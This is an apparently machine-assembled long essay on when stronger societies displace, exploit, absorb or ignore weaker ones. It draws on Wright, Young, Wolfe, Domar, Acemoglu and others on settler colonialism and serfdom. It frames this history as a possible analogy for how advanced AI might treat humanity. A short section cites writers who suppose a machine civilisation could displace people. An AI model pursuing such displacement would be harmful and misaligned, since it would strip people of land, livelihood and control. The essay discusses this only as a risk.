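# Marginalisation or exploitation: what happens when a more capable civilisation meets a less capable one, and what this suggests about advanced AI

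## What marginalisation and exploitation mean, and the history they are drawn from

When a more capable society takes over the territory of a less capable one, it may drive off the people living there and use the land itself, or keep them close by and live partly off their work. European settlers did the first across most of North America and the second in much of southern Africa, though in both places they began by taking the land. Historians and sociologists have long asked what decides between the two. Some people now ask the same question about advanced AI, meaning AI systems that can do most or all work at least as well as humans. They expect such systems to be built and want to know what would then happen to people.

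### Exploitation and marginalisation

The pairing of North America with southern Africa comes from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*. Wright uses it to pin down the word exploitation, which in ordinary speech covers almost any unfair bargain. In Wright's stricter sense, one group exploits another only if three conditions hold together:

1. The exploiters' material welfare depends on the material deprivation of the exploited. One side does well because the other does badly.
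2. That dependence works through exclusion. The exploiters keep the exploited away from some productive resource, such as land or machinery.
3. Exclusion benefits the exploiters because it lets them appropriate the labour effort of the people they exclude.

Serfdom, one of Wright's examples, is a clear case of exploitation. Serfs had to work part of each week on the lord's land, and spent the rest on plots to which they held some customary title. If a serf ran away to a town, the lord had the right to bring him back, because the lord had lost part of the serf's labour. Slave owners had a far more complete claim on the worker, and employers have a weaker one, since workers under capitalism own their labour and sell it. An arrangement can still be exploitation when the worker is paid a wage. People can use this definition without sharing Wright's politics. Wright remarks that a person can reject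 the moral judgement the word implies and still see that getting effort out of other people is a real problem for those who live off it.

The first two conditions can do great damage even without the third. Settlers in both North America and South Africa grew richer by shutting indigenous people out of the land. In South Africa, the settlers then relied on those people, first as tenant farmers and farm labourers and later as mineworkers. According to Wright, settlers in North America did not, and so had no stake in indigenous people's survival. He calls the North American pattern "nonexploitative economic oppression". His account is a simplification, since the fur trade, for example, relied largely on the work of Native American hunters.

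Marginalisation is a shorter and slightly broader term for Wright's category. A people is marginalised when a stronger side excludes them from land, resources or influence and does not want their work. Wright's category covers only cases in which the excluders profit from the exclusion, while marginalisation also includes cases in which they gain little. The results of marginalisation range from comfortable irrelevance to extinction.

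In *Five Faces of Oppression*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young (2014) makes the same distinction, but for groups within modern societies, chiefly the United States. She lists exploitation and marginalisation as separate forms of oppression, alongside powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. She describes exploitation as a steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to benefit another. The marginalised are "people the system of labor cannot or will not use". Her examples include workers who lose their jobs and cannot find new ones, young people who never find a first job, and American Indians on reservations.

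Young thought marginalisation "perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression", in a passage that Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) dates to 1990, because it excludes a whole category of people from useful participation in social life and so exposes them to severe deprivation and possibly extermination. Young considered marginalisation unjust even when a welfare state feeds and houses the people concerned, because two harms remain. Those who depend on welfare come under the often arbitrary authority of officials, who decide what they need and can override their privacy and choices. They also lose the chance to use their abilities in ways that others recognise.

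Young's ranking is a hedged judgement, and Young does not check it against any count of deaths. Slave plantations and colonial mines killed a great many of the people whose labour they relied on. The argument establishes only that people whose work nobody wants lack one source of protection that exploited people have, however badly that protection may serve them.

Young also differs from Wright on how such a condition comes about. In Wright's scheme, the excluded lose because somebody gains. Young argues that oppression can grow out of ordinary rules and habits, carried on by people doing their jobs, and that an oppressed group need not have a corresponding oppressing group. On this view, a people can be marginalised without anyone intending it.

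### What farming and industry changed

For most of the human past, everyone was a forager, living by hunting and gathering. In a definition that *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* treats as typical, foragers differ from farmers in that they do not directly control the breeding of the plants and animals they eat. People in several parts of the world began to farm from about 12,000 years ago, after the last ice age, and farming took thousands of years to spread.

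Farming produced more food from the same land, so more people could live on it. In a 2023 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, the historian Ian Morris said that foragers moved in bands of a couple of dozen, following plants and animals through the seasons. Farmers settled in permanent villages and in time acquired chiefs and kings. Their numbers and organisation gave them an advantage over their neighbours, but they may not have lived better than foragers. Lee and Daly (1999) recall that the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers "the original affluent society", because they could meet their material needs without much effort.

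Organisation mattered most in war. According to Palomar College's anthropology teaching material, most foragers had small communities with no permanent leaders and no full-time specialists who did not produce food, while societies living off intensive agriculture had social classes and hierarchies of leaders and bureaucrats. Taxing grain let rulers feed soldiers all year round and keep an army in the field, which a band in which everyone hunted or gathered could not do. Foragers did know how to fight. Morris, on evidence he admits is thin, puts the odds of dying by violence at something like one in ten in the ice age, against roughly one in a hundred in the twentieth century.

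Foragers made up about 1 per cent of the world's population in AD 1500 and 0.001 per cent in 2000, according to figures that *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* takes from earlier work. Their share fell a thousandfold while world population grew only about twelvefold, from roughly half a billion to six billion, so their numbers must also have dropped, from around five million to around 60,000. The percentages do not measure how many foragers died, how many lost their land, and how many took up another way of life or had children who did.

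The second transition began in Britain after about 1750, when manufacturers learned to power their factories with fossil fuels. Morris measures its size by the energy each person uses, including food. He estimates that the earliest modern humans used 4,000 to 6,000 kilocalories a day. The average American today uses about 230,000, roughly forty to sixty times as much. Industry also changed what wealth consisted of. Beren (2024) points out in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that capital before the industrial revolution was mostly farmland, and the people who mattered to its owners were the tenants who worked it.

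The military gap could be as wide as the economic one. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of Japan after the Meiji restoration of 1868, when the samurai, the most skilled swordsmen in the world, were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery, despite their years of training.

Western Europe was powerful before it industrialised, however. In another interview, *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris dates the start of the climb in energy use in the British Isles, France and Spain to about 1600, when those countries were mastering the Atlantic. Spain had overthrown the Inca empire in the 1530s, more than two centuries before the age of coal.

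In the two transitions, farmers displaced the foragers they met, while industrial powers subordinated the farmers they met and lived partly off their work. This suggests a simple rule, but it needs checking against more cases. The Inca empire already fits it awkwardly, since Spain and the Incas were both farming societies. Wright's pair does too, because Europeans from broadly similar societies settled in North America and in South Africa, so the stronger side's stage of development cannot alone explain why the outcomes differed. The settlers may have wanted different things in the two places, or the peoples they met may have differed in some way that mattered.

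### Four outcomes

The winners can also absorb the people they defeat, rather than expel them or force them to work. Morris observes that other animals have to chase off or annihilate defeated neighbours, while human groups can take them into their own community, which is why the communities of the winners have tended to grow. We therefore need to distinguish four outcomes.

- **Displacement** is marginalisation in which people lose the territory they lived on. The newcomers may expel them, kill them or simply come to outnumber them.
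- **Exploitation** is the outcome in which the stronger side takes the product of the weaker side's work, and so depends on that work continuing.
- **Absorption** happens when members of the weaker society adopt the stronger one's way of life and merge into it. Their descendants survive, but the society does not.
- **Being left alone** means that the weaker society keeps its land and its way of life, usually because the stronger side does not want the place or cannot easily reach it.

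These categories are less distinct than the list suggests. Black South Africans lost most of their land, but this was not displacement in the sense above, because the settlers still wanted their labour. Losing the land was part of what pushed them into working for others. Taking the defeated into the community, as Morris puts it, can also fit more than one category. The conquerors he has in mind wanted their new subjects to plough the fields and pay taxes, which is exploitation, even if the subjects' grandchildren later became indistinguishable from everyone else.

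Displacement and absorption can also look the same from a distance, since a people disappears in both cases. According to Cultural Survival's *Hunters and Gatherers*, forager societies have disappeared through both extermination and assimilation, and those that remain live in relatively inaccessible places, in remote jungles or the Arctic. Even so, nearly all forager societies today rely at least partly on farmers, herders or industrial economies, according to the archaeologist Robert Kelly, cited in a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. The surviving societies are also a poor sample of how foragers fared, because most of them live on land that farmers had little reason to take.

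### Why people who study AI took up the comparison

Because the history of machines has few cases of people facing something more capable than they are, some writers turn to the history of conquest, which has many. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Henry Kissinger asked whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. Carvalho argues that if AI advances far and fast enough, earlier rounds of automation may be a poor guide, and the closest precedent for the worst case would be what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Carvalho's main concern is that the people who control AI might no longer need anyone else. Others look to the transitions to farming and industry. Beren uses the industrial one to argue that owning capital will not secure lasting control once the economy changes form, and a forum post, *If AI is normal technology,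 history is not reassuring*, warns that the long-run gains from both transitions hide harms that lasted for generations. In the 2023 interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the United States is fairly peaceful now but began by forcing other people off their land, and suggested that a civilisation of machines might follow the same course. Morris asked whether machines would want land at all, and found it difficult to think what else they would compete with humans for. He had earlier raised energy as a possibility, but expected machines far more intelligent than people to find new sources of it. *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (Degroot, 2026) also considers needs, and proposes that humanity should align itself with the needs of AI as well as aligning AI with its own.

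## The view that the winners' needs decide

On one view, which of these outcomes follows depends mostly on what the stronger side needs, and much less on how it feels about the weaker side. A conqueror who needs people to plough, dig or carry will keep them alive and within reach, while one who needs only their land has a reason to get rid of them.

### The protection that comes from being needed

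Wright makes the main argument for this view, which is that exploiters live off other people's effort and lose their income when it stops, and this limits how much violence they can use. He illustrates the point with a nineteenth-century American saying, that the only good Indian was a dead one. Employers have no equivalent saying about workers, because they may want workers to be obedient or conscientious but need them alive.

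Being needed also gives people some bargaining power. Even slaves keep some control over how hard and how carefully they work, so their masters have to pay for supervision, surveillance and punishment, and the slaves can raise these costs. Wright counts this ability as a real form of power. People whose work nobody wants may still be able to fight, but they can't bargain by withholding it.

In Australia, for example, the cattle industry was one of the few that relied on Aboriginal workers. The historian Cyrus Schayegh (2024) recalls in *Settler colonial studies* that Gurindji stockmen in the Northern Territory went on strike for equal pay in 1966 and won it with help from the trade unions.

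According to Wright, settlers' violence was limited in South Africa, where they needed the indigenous people, but not in North America, where they could pursue genocide as a strategy when Native Americans resisted the loss of their land. Wright offers this contrast as an illustration in a single paragraph and does not test it against the history of either place.

Neither protection is complete. The restraint on violence depends on the cost of replacing a worker, so an owner who can cheaply buy another slave loses little by working one to death. An exploiter's need for workers may also keep them alive while making them less free. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can use force as well as wages. In the model, the employer spends more on force when a worker's effort is worth more, so a coerced worker is better off under a less productive master.

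### "Work for me" and "go away"

The historian Lorenzo Veracini sums up the contrast as two commands. Colonisers tell the people they conquer, "you, work for me", while settler colonisers tell them, "you, go away". Veracini and the late Patrick Wolfe are the most cited authors in settler colonial studies, a field that began in Australia and uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of colony.

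Schayegh notes that what Veracini calls transfer, or making people go away, comes in 26 kinds, ranging from killing and expulsion to confinement and assimilation. Assimilation falls on the "go away" side because once a people has merged into the settler population, nobody is left to claim the land as a separate nation.

According to Wolfe (2013), in *The Settler Complex*, settlers generally tried to get the local people to work for them and then gave up, with exceptions such as Spanish mining in the Andes and the Australian cattle industry. He gives three reasons why they gave up. It was unwise to rely on a population they were also trying to eliminate. People held as slaves in their own country could escape to friends and relatives nearby. And native peoples died in large numbers from diseases the settlers brought, which Africans had been exposed to for centuries.

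Settlers then explained the failure by calling the natives lazy and unreliable. Wolfe counters that the same people became good workers once they were moved elsewhere. Planters in Fiji considered Fijians useless and brought in indentured workers from South Asia, but Fijians shipped to Queensland worked on sugar plantations whose owners did not want to rely on Aboriginal people.

Wolfe's best case is a comparison within the United States, which he made in his 2001 article *Land, Labor, and Difference* and returned to in 2013. White Americans wanted labour from Black people and land from Native people, whose numbers were an obstacle to getting it. In the 1830s the government forced about 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws out of the South, and slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of Black people in to grow cotton there. Slaveholders preserved their workforce, "carefully—albeit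 not kindly", and it kept growing after the country stopped importing slaves in 1808.

The rules of descent followed the same division. Under the "one-drop rule", any African ancestry made a person Black, but officials counted Native ancestry by fractions, so intermarriage could make a Native family white in official records. Wolfe remarks that Australia could become an Aboriginal nation overnight if it applied the one-drop rule to Aboriginal ancestry.

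This comparison is more informative than Wright's because the stronger side is the same in both cases. White Americans despised both peoples in the same decades but treated them in opposite ways. It is still not a clean test, because the two peoples differed in more than what white Americans wanted from them. Black Americans were far from home and had no land in America to lose.

### Four cases

If the winners' needs decide, we should be able to predict roughly what happens to the weaker side just by knowing whether the winners want its work and whether they want its land.

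| | The winners want the land | The winners do not want the land |
|---|---|---|
| **They want the work** | Exploitation after dispossession: people lose most of their land and stay on as workers | Exploitation in place, through taxes, tribute or labour dues; or slave-raiding, which takes workers away to land elsewhere |
| **They do not want the work** | Displacement by expulsion, killing or outnumbering; or absorption, which ends the claim to the land | The people are left alone |

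The table simplifies in two ways. First, winners may want things other than work and land, such as furs, allies or safe passage. These mostly belong in the top row, because the weaker people have to stay alive and active to provide them. Second, whether winners want something usually depends on what it costs. The settlers Wolfe describes gave up on native labour because it cost too much to hold. The view needs a model to account for such costs.

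### Domar's model of forced labour

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published as a journal article in 1970), the economist Evsey Domar set out to explain why Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. The Muscovite state was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates. The estates were worth little without peasants, and the peasants were leaving for better soil to the east and south-east, which Russia opened up by conquering the Volga from 1552. Landowners competed for the workers who remained, and the soldiers lost out to richer lords. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

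Domar rebuilds this history in four steps.

1. Suppose that good land is available everywhere and that an extra worker always adds as much as the last one did. A family can then farm for itself, and it will work for a landlord only if he pays as much as it could make alone. If he does, he has nothing left over. The country consists of family farms.
2. Now allow for tools, livestock, skill and some better-than-average land. A few owners can hire workers at a profit, but a good worker can soon save enough to start a farm. Domar's example is the American North before and during the nineteenth century.
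3. Suppose the government gives one class the sole right to own land. Peasants must now work for a landowner, but they can choose which one. The landowners bid against each other until wages take up almost everything a worker produces.
4. Finally, the government forbids peasants to leave. The bidding stops, and each landowner can keep whatever his peasants produce beyond what they need to live.

Domar concludes that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. By free land he means land so plentiful that it earns no rent. Workers are then scarce and valuable, so an upper class that wants to live off others has to own them or stop them from leaving. Traces of this remain in Russian novels of the early nineteenth century, where a landowner's standing depends on how many "souls", or registered male peasants, he owns, and novelists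 seldom mention his acreage.

The model does not explain why a government would take the third and fourth steps. Domar admits that this seriously weakens it, because without such a government, free land leads to free farmers. The winners' needs give them a motive for coercion, but someone must also have the power to carry it out.

#### When force pays

Domar also works out when an owner would choose to keep slaves. Let F be what a free worker produces and w the wage. Let S be what a slave produces and c the cost of keeping one, including food, medical care and extra supervision. The owner will free his slaves only if

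F − S > w − c

which means that the extra output of a free worker must be greater than the extra cost. Rearranged, the owner keeps his slaves as long as S − c, the profit on a slave, is at least as large as F − w, the profit on a free worker. Where land is plentiful, competition pushes w up to F and the profit on a free worker falls to nothing. The rule then becomes simpler: force pays when a worker produces more than upkeep plus the cost of enforcement.

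In an invented example, a family farming for itself grows 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 40 to live on. A landlord who wants to hire the family must pay it 100 sacks, and makes nothing. If he forces the family to work for him, it works less willingly and grows 80. He gives it 40 and spends 15 on guards and catching runaways, which leaves him 25 sacks a year.

If the population grows until land is scarce, one more free family adds only 45 sacks to the harvest, and will work for 45 because it has nowhere better to go. A forced family adds 36 sacks but still costs 55, so the landlord loses 19 sacks a year on each one. He does better to hire free workers and live on the rent of his land, and so the slaves, as Domar put it, "become free provided they stay poor".

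The example also puts a figure on the restraint Wright describes. While land is plentiful, a landlord who kills a family loses 25 sacks a year. If he can buy another family for the price of ten sacks, he loses only those ten and has less reason to hold back.

#### Adding the land

Domar's landlords choose between forced and free workers, and none of them considers clearing the people off. The model can cover displacement with two more quantities, which are not in Domar's paper. One is the yearly return on the family's land if somebody else uses it, after paying for whatever labour that takes. The other is the cost of removing the family, including any fighting, spread over the years. The winner then compares three options:

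- leaving the family alone, which brings in nothing;
- forcing it to work, which brings in its product minus upkeep and enforcement;
- removing it, which brings in the return on the land minus the cost of removal.

With the earlier numbers, forcing the family to work is worth 25 sacks a year to the winner. Suppose the land would return 50 sacks a year to new users and removing the family costs 15. Removal is then worth 35, so the family loses its home. If the family and its neighbours fight hard enough to raise the cost of removal to 30, removal is worth only 20, and the winner keeps them as workers. If they can escape so easily that enforcement costs 45 sacks instead of 15, forcing them to work loses 5 sacks a year. The winner then removes them if the land returns 50 sacks and leaves them alone if it returns 10.

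In Domar's first step, land is so plentiful that it earns nothing, and no one would pay to clear it of its inhabitants. Displacement becomes worthwhile when the newcomers are short of land and can use it without the inhabitants' labour, for example by grazing sheep, which needs few workers, or by using other available workers. This gives Wolfe's comparison an economic logic, because bringing in slaves or indentured workers made native land more valuable to settlers and native labour easier to do without.

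Winners who want both land and work can take most of the land and leave people too little to live on, so that hunger forces them to work for the winners and fewer guards are needed. This may not be enough, because, as Domar's third step shows, employers will bid up wages if workers are scarce and the landless can choose their employer. Employers therefore also have an interest in laws that restrict where people may live and work.

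### Tests on European serfdom

The Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, killed a large part of the population and made labour very scarce. By Domar's reasoning, lords should then have restricted peasants' freedom further, but serfdom declined in western Europe.

Domar raised this difficulty himself and conceded that his hypothesis was "of little value" for the period. He suggested that English landowners could not unite behind new restrictions because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. He also wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need little labour, but legal exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

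Other historians took the episode as a refutation. Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that the shortage of people had freed the serfs, because a peasant who disliked his lord could find an empty farm or a job in town. Robert Brenner pointed out that after the same loss of people, serfdom weakened in western Europe but grew harsher in the east. He concluded that class struggle had decided the outcome, rather than the supply of land and labour.

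Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how both results could come from one mechanism. Their employer first spends money on what they call guns, which covers guards, friendly courts, the confiscation of identity papers and anything else that makes it worse for a worker to refuse. The worker then accepts the employer's terms if they are at least as good as leaving and suffering the penalty. When labour becomes scarce, two things happen:

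- The goods that workers produce become more expensive, so their effort is worth more and force pays better. This is Domar's effect.
- Wages rise elsewhere, so workers have somewhere better to go. They become harder to hold and less profitable to coerce.

Labour scarcity increases coercion if it raises the value of what workers produce by more than it raises the value of their alternatives. In western Europe, growing towns may have helped peasants become free by giving them better alternatives. In eastern Europe, towns were few and weak while western buyers wanted eastern grain, so lords had more to gain from force and peasants had fewer places to run to.

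This repairs Domar's argument, but a theory in which scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion fits both halves of Europe and would also have fitted the reverse pattern. It needs a test that measures scarcity and the alternatives separately from the outcome.

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, carried out such a test on Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. They used a 1757 tax register that recorded how many days of work each village owed its lord. All the villages were under the same crown and laws, which removes the differences between countries that had made earlier comparisons hard to interpret. The average village among the 11,349 had between 13 and 14 households and owed 27 days of human labour a week, though some owed none.

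Lords took more forced labour where labour was scarcer, that is, where each household had more land. In about three-quarters of the villages, 10 per cent more land per household went with roughly 2 to 3.4 per cent more days of human labour. When Klein and Ogilvie also counted the work of draught animals, the effect was about three times as large. They consider reverse causation unlikely, because village charters had fixed the size of farms long before and serfs could not move without permission.

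The effect faded in villages with the most land per household. Klein and Ogilvie think the few serfs there needed most of their time to feed themselves, so lords had reached a physical limit on the labour they could take. *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (Klein and Ogilvie 2018), a shorter account, adds that lords granted temporary relief from forced labour in villages that the Thirty Years War had emptied. Nearby towns made almost no difference to how much labour the lords took. Only 3 to 4 per cent of people in the Habsburg Empire, which included Bohemia, lived in towns of more than 5,000 inhabitants. This fits the idea that eastern serfs had few alternatives, but it also means Bohemia cannot show what happens where serfs have good ones.

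The Bohemian data describe a single year, but Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, followed Estonian manors through three plagues, the last of which killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population in 1710–12. Deaths varied widely even between neighbouring manors, and Raster found no local feature that predicted them, so the plague worked somewhat like an experiment. Manors that lost more people later demanded more days of work for the same amount of land. By the higher of two estimates for the last plague, a manor whose losses were one standard deviation greater demanded about five extra days a week on a standard unit of roughly six hectares, against an average of 27. That estimate is imprecise, and the effects of the two earlier plagues were much smaller, around half a day or less. Raster also found that scarcity led to more coercion where serfs had fewer alternatives, as Acemoglu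 and Wolitzky would expect.

Need therefore affects how hard the strong press the weak, at least where the strong are firmly in control and the weak have few ways out. But the evidence covers only the top row of the table. Bohemian and Estonian lords already had peasants and wanted to keep them, so their records cannot show what lords with no use for peasants would have done.

### Can land and labour be separated?

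Several critics deny that the two needs are as separate as Wolfe and Veracini suppose. The historian Robin Kelley objected in 2017 that settlers in South Africa wanted the land and the labour but not the people, meaning that they set out to break up settled African communities while putting their members to work. Kelley also pointed out that the Africans whom traders shipped to America were indigenous people taken from their own land. Sai Englert has argued that settler colonies have combined exploitation and elimination in varying proportions. In Englert's view, settler colonies are distinctive because settlers of every class, including workers, fight for a share of what they take from the natives.

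Another objection is to how scholars choose the cases. Schayegh notes that they generally count a place as a settler colony only if the settlers became the majority and won independence. This leaves mainly the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and arguably Israel. French Algeria is excluded despite its large settler population, and Wolfe classed South Africa as a colony with settlers rather than a settler colony. If scholars classify places as settler colonies according to whether the settlers replaced the natives, then it is nearly true by definition that settler colonies replace natives.

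Schayegh also describes cases in which the winners disagreed about what they needed. In Palestine under Ottoman and then British rule, large Jewish farm owners employed tens of thousands of Palestinians, who were cheaper than Jewish workers. Labour Zionist settlers attacked the owners for this. Employers and labourers from the same settler community can want opposite things from the people already there, and the outcome then depends on which group prevails.

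Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, makes a Marxist version of the complaint. Davies argues that Wolfe built a general theory on Australia, though the theory did not fit Australia well, and then reduced the settlers to a fixed will to eliminate. A permanent "logic of elimination" is not an explanation by needs. Needs can change when prices, technology or the supply of other workers change, and on the needs view the treatment of the weaker side should then change too.

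Defenders can answer much of this criticism by giving up the idea of two kinds of colony but keeping the distinction between the two needs. A response to one critic in the Indian publication The Wire defends the dichotomy between land and labour as important "both conceptually and politically". The distinction still holds if some conquerors have both needs. Kelley's South Africa belongs in the top left of the table, and Englert's varying proportions fit the extended model if the costs of force and removal vary from place to place. The problem of choosing cases by their outcome is harder to answer. Anyone can explain an expulsion afterwards by saying that the winners did not need the people, so the view is informative only where there is separate evidence of what the winners needed, as there is for Bohemia.

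Despite this evidence, the winners' needs do not determine how hard it is to keep people as forced workers. Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, who founded New Orleans, wanted workers for Louisiana, and Native people lived all around him. According to Wolfe, he advised the French crown to exchange local Native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. Native people sent to an island could hardly run away, and Africans brought to Louisiana would be too afraid of the surrounding Native peoples to try.

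## The view that the weaker society's own features decide

Bienville's advice suggests another explanation. Perhaps conquerors mostly want the same things, and the outcome depends on how many people the weaker society has, whether they produce anything a ruler can collect, whether they can escape, and which diseases they and the newcomers can survive.

One Spanish expedition comes close to a controlled comparison. Early in 1536 a large Spanish force founded Buenos Aires at the mouth of the River Plate. According to Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), the few people living nearby had no permanent settlements. The Spaniards could not enslave enough of them to grow food, so the Spaniards starved, abandoned the town and retreated upriver to Asunción, in what is now Paraguay. More people lived there, and they were partly settled, so the Spaniards enslaved them and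 founded a colony. When Spain later colonised Argentina, a larger share of the colonists were settlers, and they used little forced labour. The expedition wanted workers in both places, so its aims cannot explain why it enslaved people in one and left the other.

### How many people there are

Acemoglu and his co-authors give two reasons why population density should matter. A dense population can supply many workers for mines and plantations, and it often pays taxes or tribute already, so conquerors can take over the existing system. The French did this in Vietnam and the British in India. A sparse population offers little to take, but it leaves room for Europeans to settle in large numbers. Settlers have to live under the colony's rules, so they demand secure property and political rights.

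The test is indirect, because it starts from countries' incomes today. If a small elite can seize what others earn, few people will invest. Colonies built on extraction should therefore have fallen behind once industry began to reward investment. These colonies should also be the places that were crowded and prosperous in 1500. To measure conditions in 1500, Acemoglu and colleagues used the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000, estimated for 41 former colonies, and population per square kilometre of farmable land, for 91. They compared both measures with income per person in 1995.

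Former colonies where the share of people living in towns was ten percentage points lower in 1500 were about twice as rich in 1995. A population density 10 per cent higher in 1500 was associated with an income about 4 per cent lower in 1995. In 1500, about 9 per cent of people in Guatemala lived in towns, and it was an estimated 42 per cent richer than Uruguay, which had no towns. By 1995, Uruguay was about twice as rich as Guatemala.

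The density result holds without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the effect of towns shrinks by about two-fifths. With both measures in the same analysis, only density still predicts income. Among countries that Europeans never colonised, the pattern is the opposite, and those with more towns in 1500 tend to be richer today. This is why the reversal disappears when Europe is added to the sample, as the economists Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg found in work quoted in *Ancestry and Long-Run Growth Reading Club*. Something about colonisation seems to have reversed the pattern.

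Income in 1995 is a poor measure of what happened to the people of 1500. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that much of the native population of North America and New Zealand did not survive colonisation, so the people who grew rich there were mostly descended from other people. A more direct measure in their data is the share of the population that was of European descent in 1900, which averaged about 19 per cent in the less dense half of the former colonies and about 5 per cent in the denser half. Some of the gap arises because the same number of settlers forms a larger share where there are fewer natives, but being outnumbered is one way people are displaced.

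#### Following people instead of territories

Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014), in *Persistence of Fortune*, objected that the comparison follows territories rather than people. They adjusted each country's score for 1500 to reflect where the ancestors of its present population lived at the time, which makes the United States, for example, count as largely European. The reversal then disappeared, and peoples whose societies were more developed in 1500 tend to have richer descendants. *Reversals of national fortune, and social science methodologies* contrasts India, whose population was Indian five centuries ago and still is, with what is now the United States, whose population was Native American then and is now overwhelmingly of Old World descent.

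The study's online appendix contains a more damaging result. Among 37 former colonies that took in few immigrants, Chanda and colleagues found no tendency for those that were more densely populated in 1500 to be poorer now. If extraction had made dense colonies poor, the pattern should have appeared in this group too.

This weakens the explanation of why some countries are rich, but it supports the idea that population density affected what happened to the inhabitants. Territories changed places in the ranking because newcomers had largely replaced their inhabitants, who were few to begin with. In a passage quoted by EconLog (2016), Chanda and colleagues conclude that people from technologically advanced societies moved to places with low population densities, and that Old World diseases then reduced those densities further.

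The link between ancestry and income is weak when density is the measure, and it fades once Chanda and colleagues drop the four big settler countries and the city-states. In a comment on the EconLog discussion, Chanda attributed this to poor measurement of density and urbanisation in 1500, a problem that also affects the original finding.

#### Land and trade

In *The 'Reversal of Fortune'*, the historian Joe Francis (2021) accepts that population density in 1500 predicts income today but rejects institutions as the explanation. He argues that thinly populated countries grew rich because they had land to spare when trade took off in the nineteenth century. Most of what Australia could grow was not worth shipping to its distant markets until freight became cheaper, and then Europeans came to farm for export. Egypt had no spare land, and cheap factory textiles destroyed the handicrafts that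 had given its peasants work in the slack season.

If Francis is right, low population density alone did not bring settlers to Australia. The continent had been thinly populated for as long as people had lived there, and Europeans began to want large amounts of its land only when they could sell what it produced.

A country's income today is also an unreliable guide to how its colonisers treated people. In *Colonial Persistence*, a review of the research, Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025) find that forced labour and colonial land policies still have measurable effects, but that much else that colonisers did has not persisted. The expedition to the River Plate is a single case, but it is better evidence of how colonisers behaved than the 91 countries, because its records show what the Spaniards tried to do and where they failed.

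### What a ruler can collect

A large population is of little use to a conqueror who cannot take what it produces. Grain ripens at a known time, and farmers have to harvest it all at once and store it for the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to look for. Many root crops are harder to tax because farmers can leave them in the ground until they want to eat them, and the roots are heavy and soon rot once dug up.

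In *Cereals, Appropriability and Hierarchy*, Mayshar, Moav and colleagues (2016) use this difference to explain where social hierarchies arose after people took up farming. They argue that rulers appeared where an elite could take the crop, regardless of how much the land produced. The usual account, by contrast, is that farming produced a surplus, which then supported rulers.

Comparing grain growers with root growers would not settle this, because a ruler might force people to grow grain in order to tax it. The paper therefore compares regions by how well the land suits each kind of crop, which rulers did not choose. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), which announced the published version, Joram Mayshar said that the greater the advantage of cereals over tubers in a region, the more likely a hierarchy was to emerge. He called good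 land for roots and tubers "a curse of plenty" because it prevented states from forming. A replication of the published paper, *The Origin of the State*, also lists the claims that the productivity of the land had no similar effect and that societies living on roots or tubers had about as little hierarchy as societies that did not farm at all.

The last claim is the most relevant to conquest. It implies that what people farm matters more to a would-be ruler than whether they farm. Foragers and root growers would both make poor subjects, and a conqueror who wanted to tax them would have to build a system from nothing. However, the study is about where states began and doesn't examine what later conquerors did to grain growers and root growers. Applying it to conquest is therefore an inference, although it fits the finding that Europeans took over tax systems where they found them.

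Root crops can still meet some of a newcomer's needs. Most peoples of the Amazon grew only as much food as they ate, but when European settlers arrived and wanted food, several tribes began growing far more manioc, a starchy root, to trade. They could supply a buyer even though no ruler had managed to tax them.

### Whether people can leave

The manioc example comes from the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who used it to argue that farming does not create a surplus by itself. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), he argues that conquest creates the surplus, because defeated villagers have to grow more to pay tribute. War was common in many places that never developed states, though. Carneiro argues that it led to states only where the losers had nowhere to go, a condition he calls circumscription.

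He compares two regions of South America. In the Amazon basin, villages stood at least 10 or 15 miles apart in a forest that people could farm almost anywhere. The villages fought often, but over revenge, women and prestige, since nobody was short of land. A beaten village could move to another part of the forest and live about as well as before. The winners had no effective way to stop it leaving, and seldom tried to take its land or make it pay tribute.

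On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in about 78 short valleys, each with mountains behind it, the sea in front and desert on both sides. As the population grew, villages began to fight over land. The losers could not flee, so those the winners did not kill or drive out stayed as subjects and paid tribute in food. In this way villages became chiefdoms, chiefdoms became kingdoms that filled a valley, and kingdoms conquered other valleys, until the Incas ruled all of Peru.

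Chiefdoms also arose along the Amazon, even though open forest stretched for hundreds of miles behind them. Carneiro argues that the river banks, with fresh silt every year and plenty of fish and turtles, were so much better than the forest that defeated groups preferred to submit and stay. Neighbours can also hem people in. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages in the middle of the territory could not easily move without running into others, and they were larger, fought more and had stronger headmen than villages at the edge.

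Carneiro admits that his account of Peru is a reconstruction from archaeology. It also concerns neighbours with similar technology, not a strong society meeting a much weaker one. The mechanism should still apply to unequal societies because it depends on how hard it is to hold people, which was also decisive for Wolfe's settlers.

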